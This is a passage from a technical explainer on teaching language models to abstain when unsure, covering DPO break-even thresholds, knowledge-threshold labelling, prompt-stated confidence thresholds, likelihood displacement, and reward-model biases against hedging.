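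The reference model can also move the break-even point. If it is 1,000 times as likely to answer as to say "I don't know", the break-even point falls from 0.5 to about 0.33 with β = 0.1, as if a wrong answer lost only half a point. A model that is right 40% of the time would answer about 95% of the time.

An ordinary chat model may favour answering by much more than that, because it rarely abstains and is even less likely to abstain using one particular sentence. If it favoured answering by ten billion to one, the break-even point would be 0.09. This is another reason for Cheng and colleagues' preliminary round of SFT, though SFT can also make the model too inclined to abstain. If the reference favours abstaining by 1,000 to 1, the break-even point rises to about 0.67.

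A developer can choose a different level by multiplying the loss on each pair that prefers an abstention by a weight L. The last term of the formula becomes (1/β) × log(p / (L(1 − p))), which is zero when p = L/(1 + L), so the weight sets the threshold as the penalty does in the scoring rule. With L = 3, β = 0.1 and an even reference, the model answers about 0.1% of the time at p = 0.6 and 95% of the time at p = 0.8.

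The weight doesn't cancel the reference model's bias. If the reference favours answering by 1,000 to 1, a weight of 3 puts the break-even point at 0.60 instead of 0.75. Raising the weight to about 6 restores it to 0.75.

Real training will only approximate this. Cheng and colleagues made one pass through their pairs at a low learning rate, which may leave a model closer to its reference than an exact fit would. Also, if a model can distinguish some of its right answers from its wrong ones, training can make the right ones more likely without changing how often it abstains.

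### What a knowledge threshold does instead

In Cheng and colleagues' recipe, all the pairs for a question rank answering and abstaining in the same order, so they don't occur in the proportions p and 1 − p. A model that fit these pairs exactly would always abstain on the Suez Canal question if the knowledge threshold were 1.0, and always answer it if the threshold were 0.5.

The knowledge threshold sets the required confidence. A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 0.9 to a penalty of 9. Taken literally, the default threshold of 1.0 corresponds to an infinite penalty.

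Because the labels come from only ten samples, the level is a little different in practice. A question that the model gets right 93% of the time has about an even chance of getting all ten samples correct. Suppose the model can recognise such questions but can't tell how their ten samples turned out, every question supplies one pair, and the reference model favours neither response. By the same derivation, the model should then start answering new questions at about 0.93, which corresponds to a penalty of about 14. A threshold of 0.5 would put the level at about 0.45, and one of 0.1 would put it at about 0.07.

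Weighting the pairs has less effect here. With a threshold of 0.5, a weight of 3 on the pairs that prefer abstention raises the level from 0.45 to only about 0.56, because most questions well above the threshold supply no such pairs. A developer who uses hard labels should therefore adjust the threshold rather than the weight.

Cheng and colleagues tested ten thresholds, from 0.1 to 1.0, by training Llama-2-7b-chat with SFT on each set of labels. As the threshold rose, the model answered fewer questions correctly and abstained on more of the unknown ones. Their measure of truthfulness also rose, and they concluded that a high threshold helps the model distinguish known questions from unknown ones.

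That conclusion is doubtful, because a higher threshold labels more questions unknown, and abstaining on those earns credit. If the test questions were relabelled along with the training questions, the score could rise without the model getting better at judging what it knows.

They tried DPO at only two thresholds, 0.5 and 1.0, and which one gave higher truthfulness depended on whether they mixed in a small amount of SFT. With SFT, truthfulness was 72.4 at 0.5 and 77.9 at 1.0. Without it, the scores were 74.3 and 66.1, because only the model trained at 1.0 had trouble with the abstention sentence. These scores don't show how many more questions the model declined, so the effect of the threshold on coverage is much better established for SFT than for DPO.

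### One model with adjustable caution

To avoid retraining a model for every level of caution, which takes a lot of compute, Cheng and colleagues adapted hindsight instruction relabeling (HIR), a method that turns feedback into instructions. They combined the data from all ten thresholds and put a "knowledge expression confidence level" in front of each question, equal to 1.1 minus the threshold. A level of 1.0 corresponded to the most permissive labels and 0.1 to the strictest. They also added a set at level 0 in which every target was an abstention. They then trained one model on all the data with SFT, so that a user could change its caution by changing the number in the prompt.

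The level a user requests goes down as the required confidence goes up. For example, a user who wants the behaviour learned from a threshold of 0.8 has to ask for a level of 0.3.

At the strictest ordinary setting, the HIR model got 27.4% of the TriviaQA questions right, compared with 28.6% for the model trained only on that setting's labels. Its truthfulness score was slightly higher, at 75.9 against 74.7. On Natural Questions, its truthfulness score was 72.3 against 69.9, the highest of any method tested on that dataset. The two approaches also had similar rates of correct answers and correct abstentions at the other thresholds. So combining the levels did little harm, at least when the prompt used a level from training.

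### Do models follow a stated threshold?

Even without such training, an ordinary model might follow an instruction to answer only when it is 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues tested this in February 2026 on four leading models, using SimpleQA. All four abstained more as the stated threshold rose. With a penalty of 1, telling the models about the scoring raised Gemini 3 Pro's average score from 0.43 to 0.46 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 also improved. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores, so each would have scored higher by never answering.

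Other tests also found that models adjust too little. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Gemma 27B abstained more when its instructions set a higher threshold, but a one-point rise in its confidence offset only about 0.66 points of threshold. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models kept answering as the stated penalty grew, until their average scores turned negative on two sets of very hard questions. The models' stated confidence hardly changed, so the problem was how they acted on it.

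The most detailed test used smaller models. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested four families of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three training stages, on questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, another set of short factual questions. Each prompt stated Kalai and colleagues' rule at a particular threshold. Some prompts also told the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain". The table shows how often the twelve models abstained on average.

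| Prompt | No threshold | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the reply line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the reply line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 barely changed abstention when the prompt included the line, and lowered it by about five percentage points when it didn't. Even a sentence that permitted "I don't know" without giving a threshold produced 55% abstention.

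With the line, abstention was already at 93% and had little room to rise. This can't fully explain the result, because the higher threshold didn't raise abstention without the line either. Four other models abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line, and the higher threshold added at most 3.4 points.

Moon also found individual decisions that were inconsistent with following a threshold. If a model declines a question when it needs to be 50% sure, it shouldn't answer the same question when it needs to be 90% sure. Without the line, such inconsistencies affected 13.5% of questions on average and 40% for one model. A model could in principle change its belief about its answer when the threshold changes, but nothing about the question gives it a reason to.

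One possible explanation is that the models lacked an accurate estimate of their chance of being right. Moon tested this by showing the models their own answers, with the probability that each was correct and the rule, and asking whether to answer or abstain. On a measure where a perfect rule-follower scores 1 and a model that ignores the threshold scores 0, the average was 0.04. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31, but even they hardly changed how often they abstained when answering questions themselves.

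These results are for models of up to 32 billion parameters, and Moon notes that the leading models in Kalai and colleagues' test did respond to the threshold. Still, the jump in abstention from 20% to 91% was mostly a response to the wording of the prompt, so a higher abstention rate does not necessarily mean that a model is being more cautious.

### Putting the threshold outside the model or into its training

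Moon also tried taking the decision away from the model. The model always answered, then judged whether its answer was true, and a separate program converted that judgement into a probability and withheld the answer if the probability was below the threshold. This responded to the threshold as intended:

| Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32% | 14% | 54% |
| 0.75 | 14% | 3% | 83% |
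| 0.9 | 4% | under 1% | 96% |

By comparison, the reply line gave 6% to 8% correct answers and about 1% wrong answers at all three thresholds. The program did clearly better at 0.5, where it allowed many more answers, but little or no better at the stricter thresholds. It also needed questions with known answers to convert the judgements into probabilities. When those questions came from TriviaQA and the test questions came from PopQA, it allowed so many wrong answers at 0.75 that abstaining on every question would have scored better.

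Training a model to follow stated thresholds had mixed results. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, to answer only when its estimated chance of being right reached a threshold given in the prompt. After training at 0.5 and 0.9, the model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a more lenient threshold not used in training. A version trained at four thresholds, as intended, answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, from 64% at 0.3 to 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt made it answer 93% of questions at 0.75.

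This helps in interpreting the HIR model's good results, because the model trained on eleven levels and Cheng and colleagues compared it with the separately trained models only at levels it had seen. Both experiments used target replies rather than preference pairs, so they don't show whether pairs would teach a model to follow a stated threshold more reliably.

A developer who needs only one level can train for it directly. Moon cites an earlier reinforcement-learning study that trained a separate model for each penalty. These models beat an external threshold at high penalties, while a single model that received the penalty in its prompt responded only weakly. In that kind of training, the reward for abstaining sets the level, and *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adjusting this reward directly controls the trade-off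 between accuracy and wrong answers.

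## How does direct preference optimization teach the ranking, and where does it fall short?

The break-even points derived above for DPO assume that the model fits its preference pairs exactly. Training moves the model towards that fit in small steps, and some steps that lower DPO's loss do little to teach the ranking.

### The loss

For one question with a chosen and a rejected reply, Rafailov and colleagues define the loss as

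loss = −log σ( β log[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)] )

Training lowers the average of this over all pairs. The symbols mean the following:

- π(chosen) and π(rejected) are the probabilities that the model in training gives to the two replies. Each is the product of the probabilities of the words in the reply.
- π_ref is the same probability under the frozen reference model.
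- β scales the difference, and common values are 0.1 or lower.
- σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns any number z into one between 0 and 1.

The expression inside the brackets is the difference between the two implicit rewards. It is zero at first because the model starts as a copy of the reference, so the loss starts at log 2, or 0.693. The loss falls when the chosen reply's implicit reward rises relative to the rejected reply's.

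Each training step raises the log-probability of the chosen reply and lowers that of the rejected one. The strength of both pushes is β times a weight, σ(reward of rejected − reward of chosen). The weight starts at 0.5, rises towards 1 if the implicit rewards rank the pair wrongly, and falls towards 0 once they rank it correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weight could make the model degenerate.

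### Two updates that pull in opposite directions

Suppose the reference model has already gone through SFT on abstentions. Asked for Kalai's birthday, it replies "I don't know" 20% of the time and "3 July" 5% of the time. The other 75% of its replies are mostly other dates. The preference pair ranks "I don't know" above "3 July".

With β = 0.1, the first step pushes "I don't know" up and "3 July" down, each with a strength of 0.05. Suppose after many steps "I don't know" has reached 40% and "3 July" has dropped to 1%. The first has doubled and the second has fallen to a fifth of its starting probability, so the ratio between them has grown tenfold. The natural logarithm of 10 is 2.3, and multiplying it by β gives 0.23. The loss is now 0.585 and the weight is 0.44.

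The same model abstains too often when asked for the capital of Australia. It outputs "Canberra" 50% of the time and "I don't know" 40% of the time. The preference pair ranks "Canberra" above "I don't know", so each training step raises the probability of "Canberra" and lowers that of "I don't know". If they reach 80% and 10%, the loss is 0.605.

The model has to take the question into account because the two kinds of pair push the probability of the abstention sentence in opposite directions. With equal numbers of each kind, changing that probability by the same factor on every question can't lower the average loss.

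When the two kinds of pair are unequal in number, a uniform change lowers the loss slightly. If 60% of the pairs prefer an answer, the best uniform change lowers the average loss only from 0.693 to 0.673, but with β = 0.1 it makes "I don't know" about 58 times less likely relative to the answers. An imbalance between the pairs can therefore change how often a model abstains without teaching it which questions it can answer correctly.

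### Pushing down the rejected reply

The model can also lower the loss on the birthday pair by making "3 July" less likely. This works just as well as making "I don't know" more likely, because the loss depends only on the gap between the two.

Making "3 July" less likely can reduce the loss even more than making "I don't know" more likely. "I don't know" started at 20%, so its probability can grow fivefold at most, whereas "3 July" can become a hundred or a million times less likely. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) show in *Rethinking DPO* that a model can make the loss arbitrarily low by pushing the probability of the rejected reply towards zero, whatever happens to that of the chosen reply.

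A proposed fix called Bounded DPO changes the loss by replacing the model's probability for the rejected reply with a mixture of that probability and the reference model's. With an even mixture, this value can't fall below half the reference model's probability, so making the rejected reply less likely soon does little to reduce the loss. The table applies both the DPO and Bounded DPO losses to the birthday pair.

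| | "I don't know" | "3 July" | Other replies | DPO loss | Bounded DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 5% | 75% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Intended result | 40% | 1% | 59% | 0.585 | 0.635 |
| Both replies fall | 10% | 0.05% | 89.95% | 0.517 | 0.694 |

In the last row, the model abstains half as often as before training and gives some other reply, such as "15 June", about 90% of the time. Yet DPO's loss is lower in this row than for the intended result, while bounded DPO's loss is slightly higher than before training.

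DPO can also make both replies less likely in practice. Cho and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on 1% of a general preference dataset for 100 passes, far more than usual, to make the trend visible. Under DPO, the probability of both the chosen and the rejected replies fell, and it fell faster for the rejected ones. Bounded DPO made the chosen replies more likely and the rejected ones less likely. It also scored slightly higher than DPO on tests of following instructions and school maths, but Cho and colleagues did not test it on abstention.

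In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the fall in the chosen reply's probability "likelihood displacement" and show that it can happen even when a model is trained on a single prompt with one-word replies. When Llama 3 8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to a low of 3%, averaged over ten runs. Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" often made "Yes" much more likely.

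In a larger experiment, Razin and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to prefer refusing unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. These refusals are not abstentions, but they resemble them in form.

Their analysis traces the problem to pairs whose two replies have similar internal representations in the model. By that reasoning, training a model to prefer "1869" to "1859" would be riskier than training it to prefer "I don't know" to "3 July". Some recipes use pairs of the first kind for questions the model sometimes gets right. The comparison is only a guess, because they also found that similar wording was a poor predictor of which pairs caused the problem.

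### A reference model that rarely abstains

The Llama 2 chat model rarely abstains, and *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports the same of Qwen3-8B, even on questions it got wrong. A reference model like this gives the wrong answer a much higher probability than the abstention that training is supposed to favour.

DPO handles pairs poorly when the reference model favours the rejected reply, because it measures how much the model has improved on the reference. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this effect "premature satisfaction" in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*. In their example, β is 1 and the reference gives the rejected reply about 20 times the probability of the chosen one. Training has reduced that ratio to 2.7. The model still favours the rejected reply, but the pair's weight in training has already dropped from 0.5 to 0.12 because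 the model has improved on the reference.

With β = 0.1, the weight falls more slowly. If the wrong answer is 1,000 times as likely as the abstention under the reference model, the weight is still 0.33 when training has made the two equally likely. If it is ten billion times as likely, the weight at that point is 0.09. The shrinking weight is a problem mostly for models that have never learned the abstention sentence, and is much less of one after a round of SFT.

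Even a better reference model can misrank many pairs in general preference data. Yuan and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3 8B on a popular dataset. The version that had already gone through preference training still gave the rejected reply the higher probability in about 45% of pairs.

Their remedy, Hybrid DPO, changes one line of the loss. When the reference model gives the rejected reply the higher probability, the loss is computed as if both replies were equally likely under that model. Otherwise, it works like ordinary DPO. In the example above, this raises the weight from 0.12 to 0.73. The model trained with Hybrid DPO gave the chosen reply the higher probability in 60.4% of test pairs, compared with 55.9% for DPO. The improvement is modest, and the test covered general instructions rather than abstention.

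Hybrid DPO also has a drawback that matters for abstention pairs. Yuan and colleagues warn that it can amplify wrong labels when the reference model correctly ranks the pair the other way. Suppose string matching marks a correct answer, "the Big Apple", as wrong, and the pair ranks "I don't know" above it. If the reference model gave the answer a much higher probability than the abstention, ordinary DPO would push less towards the abstention as training went on, but hybrid DPO would keep pushing towards it.

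### Length as a shortcut

A stock "I don't know" is always about the same length, but the answers it is ranked against usually vary in length. The abstention is shorter when a chat model answers in several sentences, and longer in Song and colleagues' image questions, where the reference answers average three to four words.

A model could therefore learn to prefer short replies instead of learning to recognize what it knows. Training on both kinds of pair gives some protection, because a model that only preferred short replies would correctly rank "I don't know" above a long wrong answer but would also rank it above a long correct one.

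The protection fails if wrong answers tend to be longer than correct ones. The model could then satisfy most pairs by abstaining whenever it would have written a long answer, even if it knew the answer. Balancing reply lengths, as *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* does with legal data, makes this shortcut less useful.

### Is a round of supervised fine-tuning enough?

The usual remedy has two parts. The first is the preliminary round of SFT described earlier. Rafailov and colleagues recommend a similar step for DPO in general. If no fine-tuned reference model is available, they make one by training on the chosen replies.

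DPO alone may not be enough to teach the ranking. Song and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 7B on questions about images, about 60% of which counted as known and 40% as unknown. After SFT, they tried preference training with plain DPO, CPO and ORPO. The last two drop the reference model and add a term that directly raises the probability of the chosen reply.

| Training | Correct, of all questions | Abstained, of unknown questions |
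|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 5% |
| SFT | 34.4% | 82% |
| SFT, then DPO | 51.9% | 14% |
| SFT, then CPO | 44.4% | 35% |
| SFT, then ORPO | 45.9% | 35% |

These figures leave out abstentions on known questions, so the three shares can't be calculated from them. After DPO, the model gave more correct answers than it had before SFT, but it also lost most of its useful abstentions. The larger 13B model showed the same pattern, with abstention on unknown questions falling from 98% after SFT to 17% after DPO.

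The 60:40 mix of questions could explain such a broad swing towards answering, since most pairs would make the abstention sentence less likely. But the mix can't be the whole explanation, because CPO and ORPO used the same data and kept more abstentions. Both methods add a loss term and drop DPO's reference model, so the comparison doesn't show which change made the difference.

Prompting also explained part of the swing. When the prompt included a few examples, the smaller DPO model abstained on 45% of the unknown questions, compared with 14% without examples. It still had some ability to recognise these questions, but used it less when the prompt had no examples.

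### Adding a fine-tuning term to the loss

The second part of the remedy is to keep some SFT going during DPO by adding α times the SFT loss on the chosen reply to the DPO loss. This extra term falls only when the chosen reply becomes more likely, so the model can't reduce it just by making the rejected reply less likely.

Cheng and colleagues tested five values of α on TriviaQA at two knowledge thresholds. The table gives their truthfulness score, which adds correct answers to abstentions on unknown questions.

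| Knowledge threshold | α = 0 | α = 0.01 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 74.28 | 72.39 | 72.06 | 72.31 | 72.08 |
| 1.0 | 66.14 | 77.89 | 76.68 | 75.55 | 75.72 |

At a threshold of 1.0, the smallest weight raised the score by almost 12 points. Without the term, DPO did worse than SFT alone, which scored 74.75. At a threshold of 0.5, every weight lowered the score by about two points.

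Only the model trained at 1.0 had trouble with the abstention sentence, which makes the 12-point gain there harder to interpret. The scoring program counted a reply as an abstention only if it contained the stock sentence, so it could mark a garbled or reworded "I don't know" as a wrong answer. Some of the gain may therefore come from better wording rather than better judgement about what the model knows.

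The size of the extra SFT term also supports this interpretation. At the start of training, DPO pushes up the probability of the chosen reply with a strength of 0.05. The SFT loss that Cheng and colleagues give is an average over the words of the reply. If the extra term uses the same average, a weight of 0.01 adds only about 1% to that push for a sentence of about 20 words. Such a small addition could plausibly repair a sentence the model almost gets right, but it is less likely to have taught the model which questions it can answer.

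*Divide-Then-Align* gives stronger evidence that the SFT term can affect abstention itself. The model in its ablations uses retrieved passages and never abstained before this training. The method trains it with DPO, an SFT term with a weight of 1, and a smaller term for classifying questions by whether the model or the passages can supply the answer. It has no preliminary round of SFT on abstentions.

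Removing the SFT term cut the F1 score for abstention, which combines how many unanswerable questions the model declines with how many of its abstentions are justified, from 63.3 to 6.7. Removing DPO instead cut the share of answerable questions it got right from 63.7% to 38.8%. The paper's precision and recall figures imply these approximate shares:

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
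| Before this training | 46% | 54% | 0% |
| All three terms | 42% | 22% | 36% |
| Without the SFT term | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| Without DPO | 26% | 12% | 62% |

(A lucky correct answer to a question labelled unanswerable counts as wrong here.)

SFT got the model to use the abstention sentence, and DPO kept the model from overusing it. Without the SFT term, the model almost never abstained and gave more wrong answers than before. When DPO was removed instead, it abstained on most questions, including many it could have answered.

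This result doesn't show why DPO alone wasn't enough. *Divide-Then-Align* attributes the problem to DPO lowering the rejected replies more than it improves the chosen ones. A starting model that never abstains would probably also cause trouble, because the gradient would be weak. But the paper's formula for the DPO loss omits the reference model, even though the text calls it the standard loss. If the training followed the formula, premature satisfaction cannot be the cause.

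### How large should the term be?

A weight that works in one setup may be far too small or too large in another. Cho and colleagues calculated the combined loss for a pair in which the reference model gives the chosen reply a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. With the weight α at 0.01 or 0.1, the loss behaved much like plain DPO. Setting α to 1 gave the intended behaviour, and setting it to 10 pulled the model far from the reference.

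With β = 0.1, even a weight of 1 pushes the chosen reply up at least ten times as hard as DPO does, and the imbalance grows as the pair's DPO weight shrinks. In the experiment with the small Qwen model, this combination drove the probability of the chosen replies towards 100% and that of the rejected ones towards 0%, a sign of overfitting.

A dominant SFT term would bring back the over-abstention that comes with imitation. Cheng and colleagues' scores at a threshold of 1.0 are consistent with this, dropping from 77.89 at the smallest SFT weight to about 75.6 at the two largest, close to the 74.75 for SFT alone.

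Another option is to choose the pairs more carefully. In experiments with safety refusals, Razin and colleagues removed the pairs whose replies had the most similar internal representations in the model, which prevented the fall in refusals more effectively than adding an SFT term. Such filtering might help when both replies in a pair are dates, but it would not fix a shortage of abstentions in the reference model.

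### What do models learn from the difference between two replies?

Even when the loss behaves well, a model may learn from a difference between the replies other than the one used to rank them. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this with maths problems in *Decomposing the Delta*. They sampled worked solutions from one model and used them to train a second, Nemotron-8B, with DPO. In the four versions of the data, the chosen and rejected solutions were both correct, both incorrect, or one of each in either order.

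All four versions improved on the starting score of about 71.1%, including the one trained to prefer incorrect solutions to correct ones. Preferring correct solutions to incorrect ones, the usual order, scored highest at 73.0%, and the worst version reached 71.9%. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit came from the quality of the reasoning, not the correctness of the final answer.

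On science and engineering questions, the two versions that rejected incorrect solutions scored about 57.2%, and the two that rejected correct ones scored about 56.7%. Lee and colleagues take this as a hint that learning to avoid bad reasoning carries over better than learning to copy good reasoning, but a half-point difference is weak support. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* found that the quality of the chosen replies matters more than that of the rejected ones. Both findings can be right, since a reply can strongly affect the gradient without its quality strongly affecting the final model.

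The order of the two replies matters in abstention pairs, because reversing a pair that ranks "I don't know" above a wrong answer such as "3 July" would train the model to guess. Order may matter less between two worked solutions, which are the same kind of reply and can both contain useful steps. However, a better score after training doesn't prove that the model learned to judge its own knowledge, because it may have learned a difference in length or style.

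The choice of rejected reply affects abstention. When *Divide-Then-Align* stopped using the model's wrong answers as rejected replies, the share of unanswerable questions the model declined fell from 65.0% to 38.5%.

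## What does a reward model learn from such pairs?

DPO trains the question-answering model directly on the pairs. The older method first trains a separate reward model on them. That takes more work, but it lets researchers check what the reward model has learned from the pairs before using its scores to train another model.

### The loss and two ways to use the score

A reward model is usually a language model whose last layer outputs a single number r for a question and a reply. For each pair, the loss is

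loss = −log σ( r(question, chosen) − r(question, rejected) )

This is the DPO loss with the reward model's scores in place of the implicit rewards. If "Canberra" scores 2 and "I don't know" scores 0.5, the loss is 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.70.

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two replies to the same question, so adding 10 to the score of every reply about Australia's capital would leave it unchanged. Pairs of answers can therefore teach a reward model which answer is better, but not whether either is good enough to give. Abstention pairs can teach it that too, because an answer is worth giving if it scores higher than "I don't know" for the same question.

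A reward model scores replies without an answer key, so it needs some knowledge of its own. Cheng and colleagues start the reward model from a copy of the model they want to train, as do Xu and colleagues. Liang, Song and colleagues (2024) do the same in *Learning to Trust Your Feelings* so that the two models have the same knowledge.

The simplest way to use the scores is best-of-n sampling. The model writes n replies, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Cheng and colleagues used ten replies from their fine-tuned model. This method doesn't change the model, but the model has to write ten replies to every question.

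Best-of-n sampling can return an abstention only if at least one of the samples is an abstention. A model that answers the birthday question with "I don't know" 20% of the time will do so at least once in ten samples about 89% of the time. If the model abstains 1% of the time, that falls to about 10%. The abstention must also score higher than every wrong date in the batch. If there are eight wrong dates and each has an independent 10% chance of outscoring the abstention, the user gets a wrong date 57% of the time.

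The second way is reinforcement learning, usually with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that changes the model in small, limited steps. Training maximises

average score − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved. If all the model's answers to a question score the same, the exact solution is

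log-odds of answering = starting model's log-odds + (1/β) × (score of answer − score of abstention)

DPO comes from the same equation, so a starting model that rarely abstains biases PPO too. A problem specific to PPO is that it learns only from replies the model produces. Liang and colleagues dealt with this by adding the first few words of the preferred reply to some training prompts.

Cheng and colleagues ran PPO on the questions they had used for the reward model, with newly sampled replies. PPO took 32 GPUs, compared with eight for DPO, but its truthfulness score on TriviaQA was lower, at 76.5 compared with 77.9 for DPO and 79.0 for best-of-ten.

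### Reward models trained on general preferences

Existing reward models trained on human judgements of helpfulness tend to penalise doubt. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and hedged ones −1.86. The human raters in the underlying data also disliked hedges. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached a high or a low confidence rating to the same reply. Reward models consistently gave the version with the high rating a better score, even for replies that human raters had rejected.

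Newer reward models still have this bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them, including the top model in a public ranking. All five favoured a wrong answer stated directly over the same wrong answer introduced by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

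Fein and colleagues reduced the bias without retraining. They calculated the average difference between the reward model's internal states for hedged and direct answers, then removed that component before scoring. After this change, the reward models scored direct wording higher on questions where they could pick out the correct answer, and hedged wording higher where they couldn't. So the models already had some information about which questions they could judge correctly, but a general bias against hedging had hidden it. Fein and colleagues did not test plain abstentions, which, unlike hedged answers, give no answer at all.

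### Testing the reward model on known and unknown questions

Xu and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback (RLKF). They trained a reward model on public helpfulness data, trained it further on abstention pairs, and then used it to train Llama 2 with PPO.

The reward model's overall GSM8K scores, given earlier, don't show how much its results differ between two kinds of question. On "known" questions, which Llama 2 always got right, the reward model should score a correct answer above an abstention. On "unknown" questions, which Llama 2 always got wrong, it should score an abstention above a wrong answer. The table gives the results for both kinds and adds those for arithmetic.

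| Training data | Arithmetic, known | Arithmetic, unknown | GSM8K, known | GSM8K, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 73.9% | 49.9% | 95.0% | 27.3% |
| Plus agreement pairs | 60.7% | 41.5% | 42.9% | 56.3% |
| Plus checked pairs | 90.3% | 83.0% | 91.6% | 41.6% |
| Plus both | 88.4% | 84.7% | 70.6% | 64.9% |

The helpfulness model did well on known GSM8K problems mainly because it usually scored any answer above an abstention. Training with both kinds of abstention pair raised its ranking accuracy by 38 points on unknown problems but lowered it by 24 points on known ones.

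Adding the percentages for known and unknown questions separates better judgement from a general shift towards abstaining. A reward model that always favoured answering would get 100% on known questions and 0% on unknown ones. One that always favoured abstaining would get the reverse, and one that chose at random would get 50% on each. All three totals are 100, so only the excess over 100 reflects an ability to tell known questions from unknown ones.

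On GSM8K, the sum rose from 122 to 136. About a third of the gain on unknown problems therefore came from better judgement, and the rest came from favouring abstention more on all problems. The reward model trained on agreement pairs alone had a sum of 99, so it could not tell the two groups apart. On arithmetic, checked pairs raised the sum from 124 to 173 and improved accuracy on both groups.

The value of the GSM8K exchange depends on how many problems the model can solve. If every misranked pair counts equally, the exchange helps when more than about 39% of the problems in the two groups are unknown. It would therefore benefit a weak model like the one Xu and colleagues used, but not one that can solve most of the problems. The reward model also scored an abstention above a correct answer on 29% of known problems, which would push the trained model to abstain too often.

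Arithmetic may have improved so much partly because a model can easily recognise a hard problem. After PPO, Llama 2 declined more multiplication and division problems and fewer addition and subtraction problems. A reward model could rank many of these pairs correctly from the operation and the length of the numbers, but a question about a birthday contains few such clues.

Liang and colleagues provide a test closer to trivia, with questions written from Wikipedia articles. Their method is also called RLKF, although it is a separate project. They trained reward models from five chat models:

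- On known questions, these ranked 66% to 94% of pairs correctly.
- On unknown questions, they ranked 82% to 89% correctly.
- On questions the model got right only some of the time, accuracy was 58% to 78%.

For each model, the first two figures add up to between 147 and 176, so the reward models could tell most known questions from unknown ones. However, the labels came from an automatic tool that agreed with a human annotator on only 81% of a sample. The tool partly used a probe of the chat model's internal state. The reward models started from the same chat models, which may have made the tool's labels easier for them to reproduce.

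Further training on abstention could also damage a reward model's judgement of ordinary replies. On three public tests of helpfulness, Xu and colleagues' final reward model agreed with human raters 66.5%, 71.0% and 63.7% of the time. UltraRM, an open reward model almost twice the size, scored 71.0%, 74.0% and 73.7%. Xu and colleagues give no scores for their model before it was trained on the abstention pairs, so the gap could instead come from its size or its original training data.

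### Declining when the score is low

A reward model can trigger abstentions even if its training data contained none. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes an early example, DeepMind's GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model that searched the web and backed each answer with a quotation. Its reward model was trained on about 33,000 human-rated pairs of answers. GopherCite sampled several answers and kept the one the reward model scored highest, but replied "I don't know" if even that score was below a fixed threshold.

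Raters counted an answer as good if it was plausible and the quotation supported it. The table shows the results converted to shares of all questions, using the approximate figures for a threshold at which the system attempted 70% of them.

| Questions | Threshold | Good | Poor | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | None | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Natural Questions | Attempts 70% | 63% | 7% | 30% |
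| ELI5 (requests for explanations) | None | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| ELI5 (requests for explanations) | Attempts 70% | 56% | 14% | 30% |

The threshold removed over half of the poor answers, though the two tests had only 115 and 121 questions. This threshold also worked better than one on the probability the answering model assigned to its own reply. This is a little surprising because the pairwise loss doesn't make scores comparable between questions. Menick and colleagues also trained the reward model to predict whether raters would find each individual answer good, which may have helped.

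Menick and colleagues' comparison of best-of-n and reinforcement learning gave a result similar to Cheng and colleagues'. With a single sample on Natural Questions, reinforcement learning produced 61% good answers and SFT 50%. When the reward model chose from 64 samples, SFT reached 80% and reinforcement learning 75%, a gap within the margin of error. Menick and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning makes the samples less varied, which leaves the reward model less to choose from.

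A good answer in this sense can still be false. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, raters found 59% of its answers plausible and supported, but 22% truthful and informative.

### Leaving claims out of long answers

A biography can contain dozens of claims. If the model can accurately give someone's workplace but not their date of birth, replying "I don't know" to the whole request would withhold correct information. It can leave the date out instead, which is equivalent to abstaining on that one claim. Unlike "I don't know", however, an omission gives the reader no sign that anything is missing.

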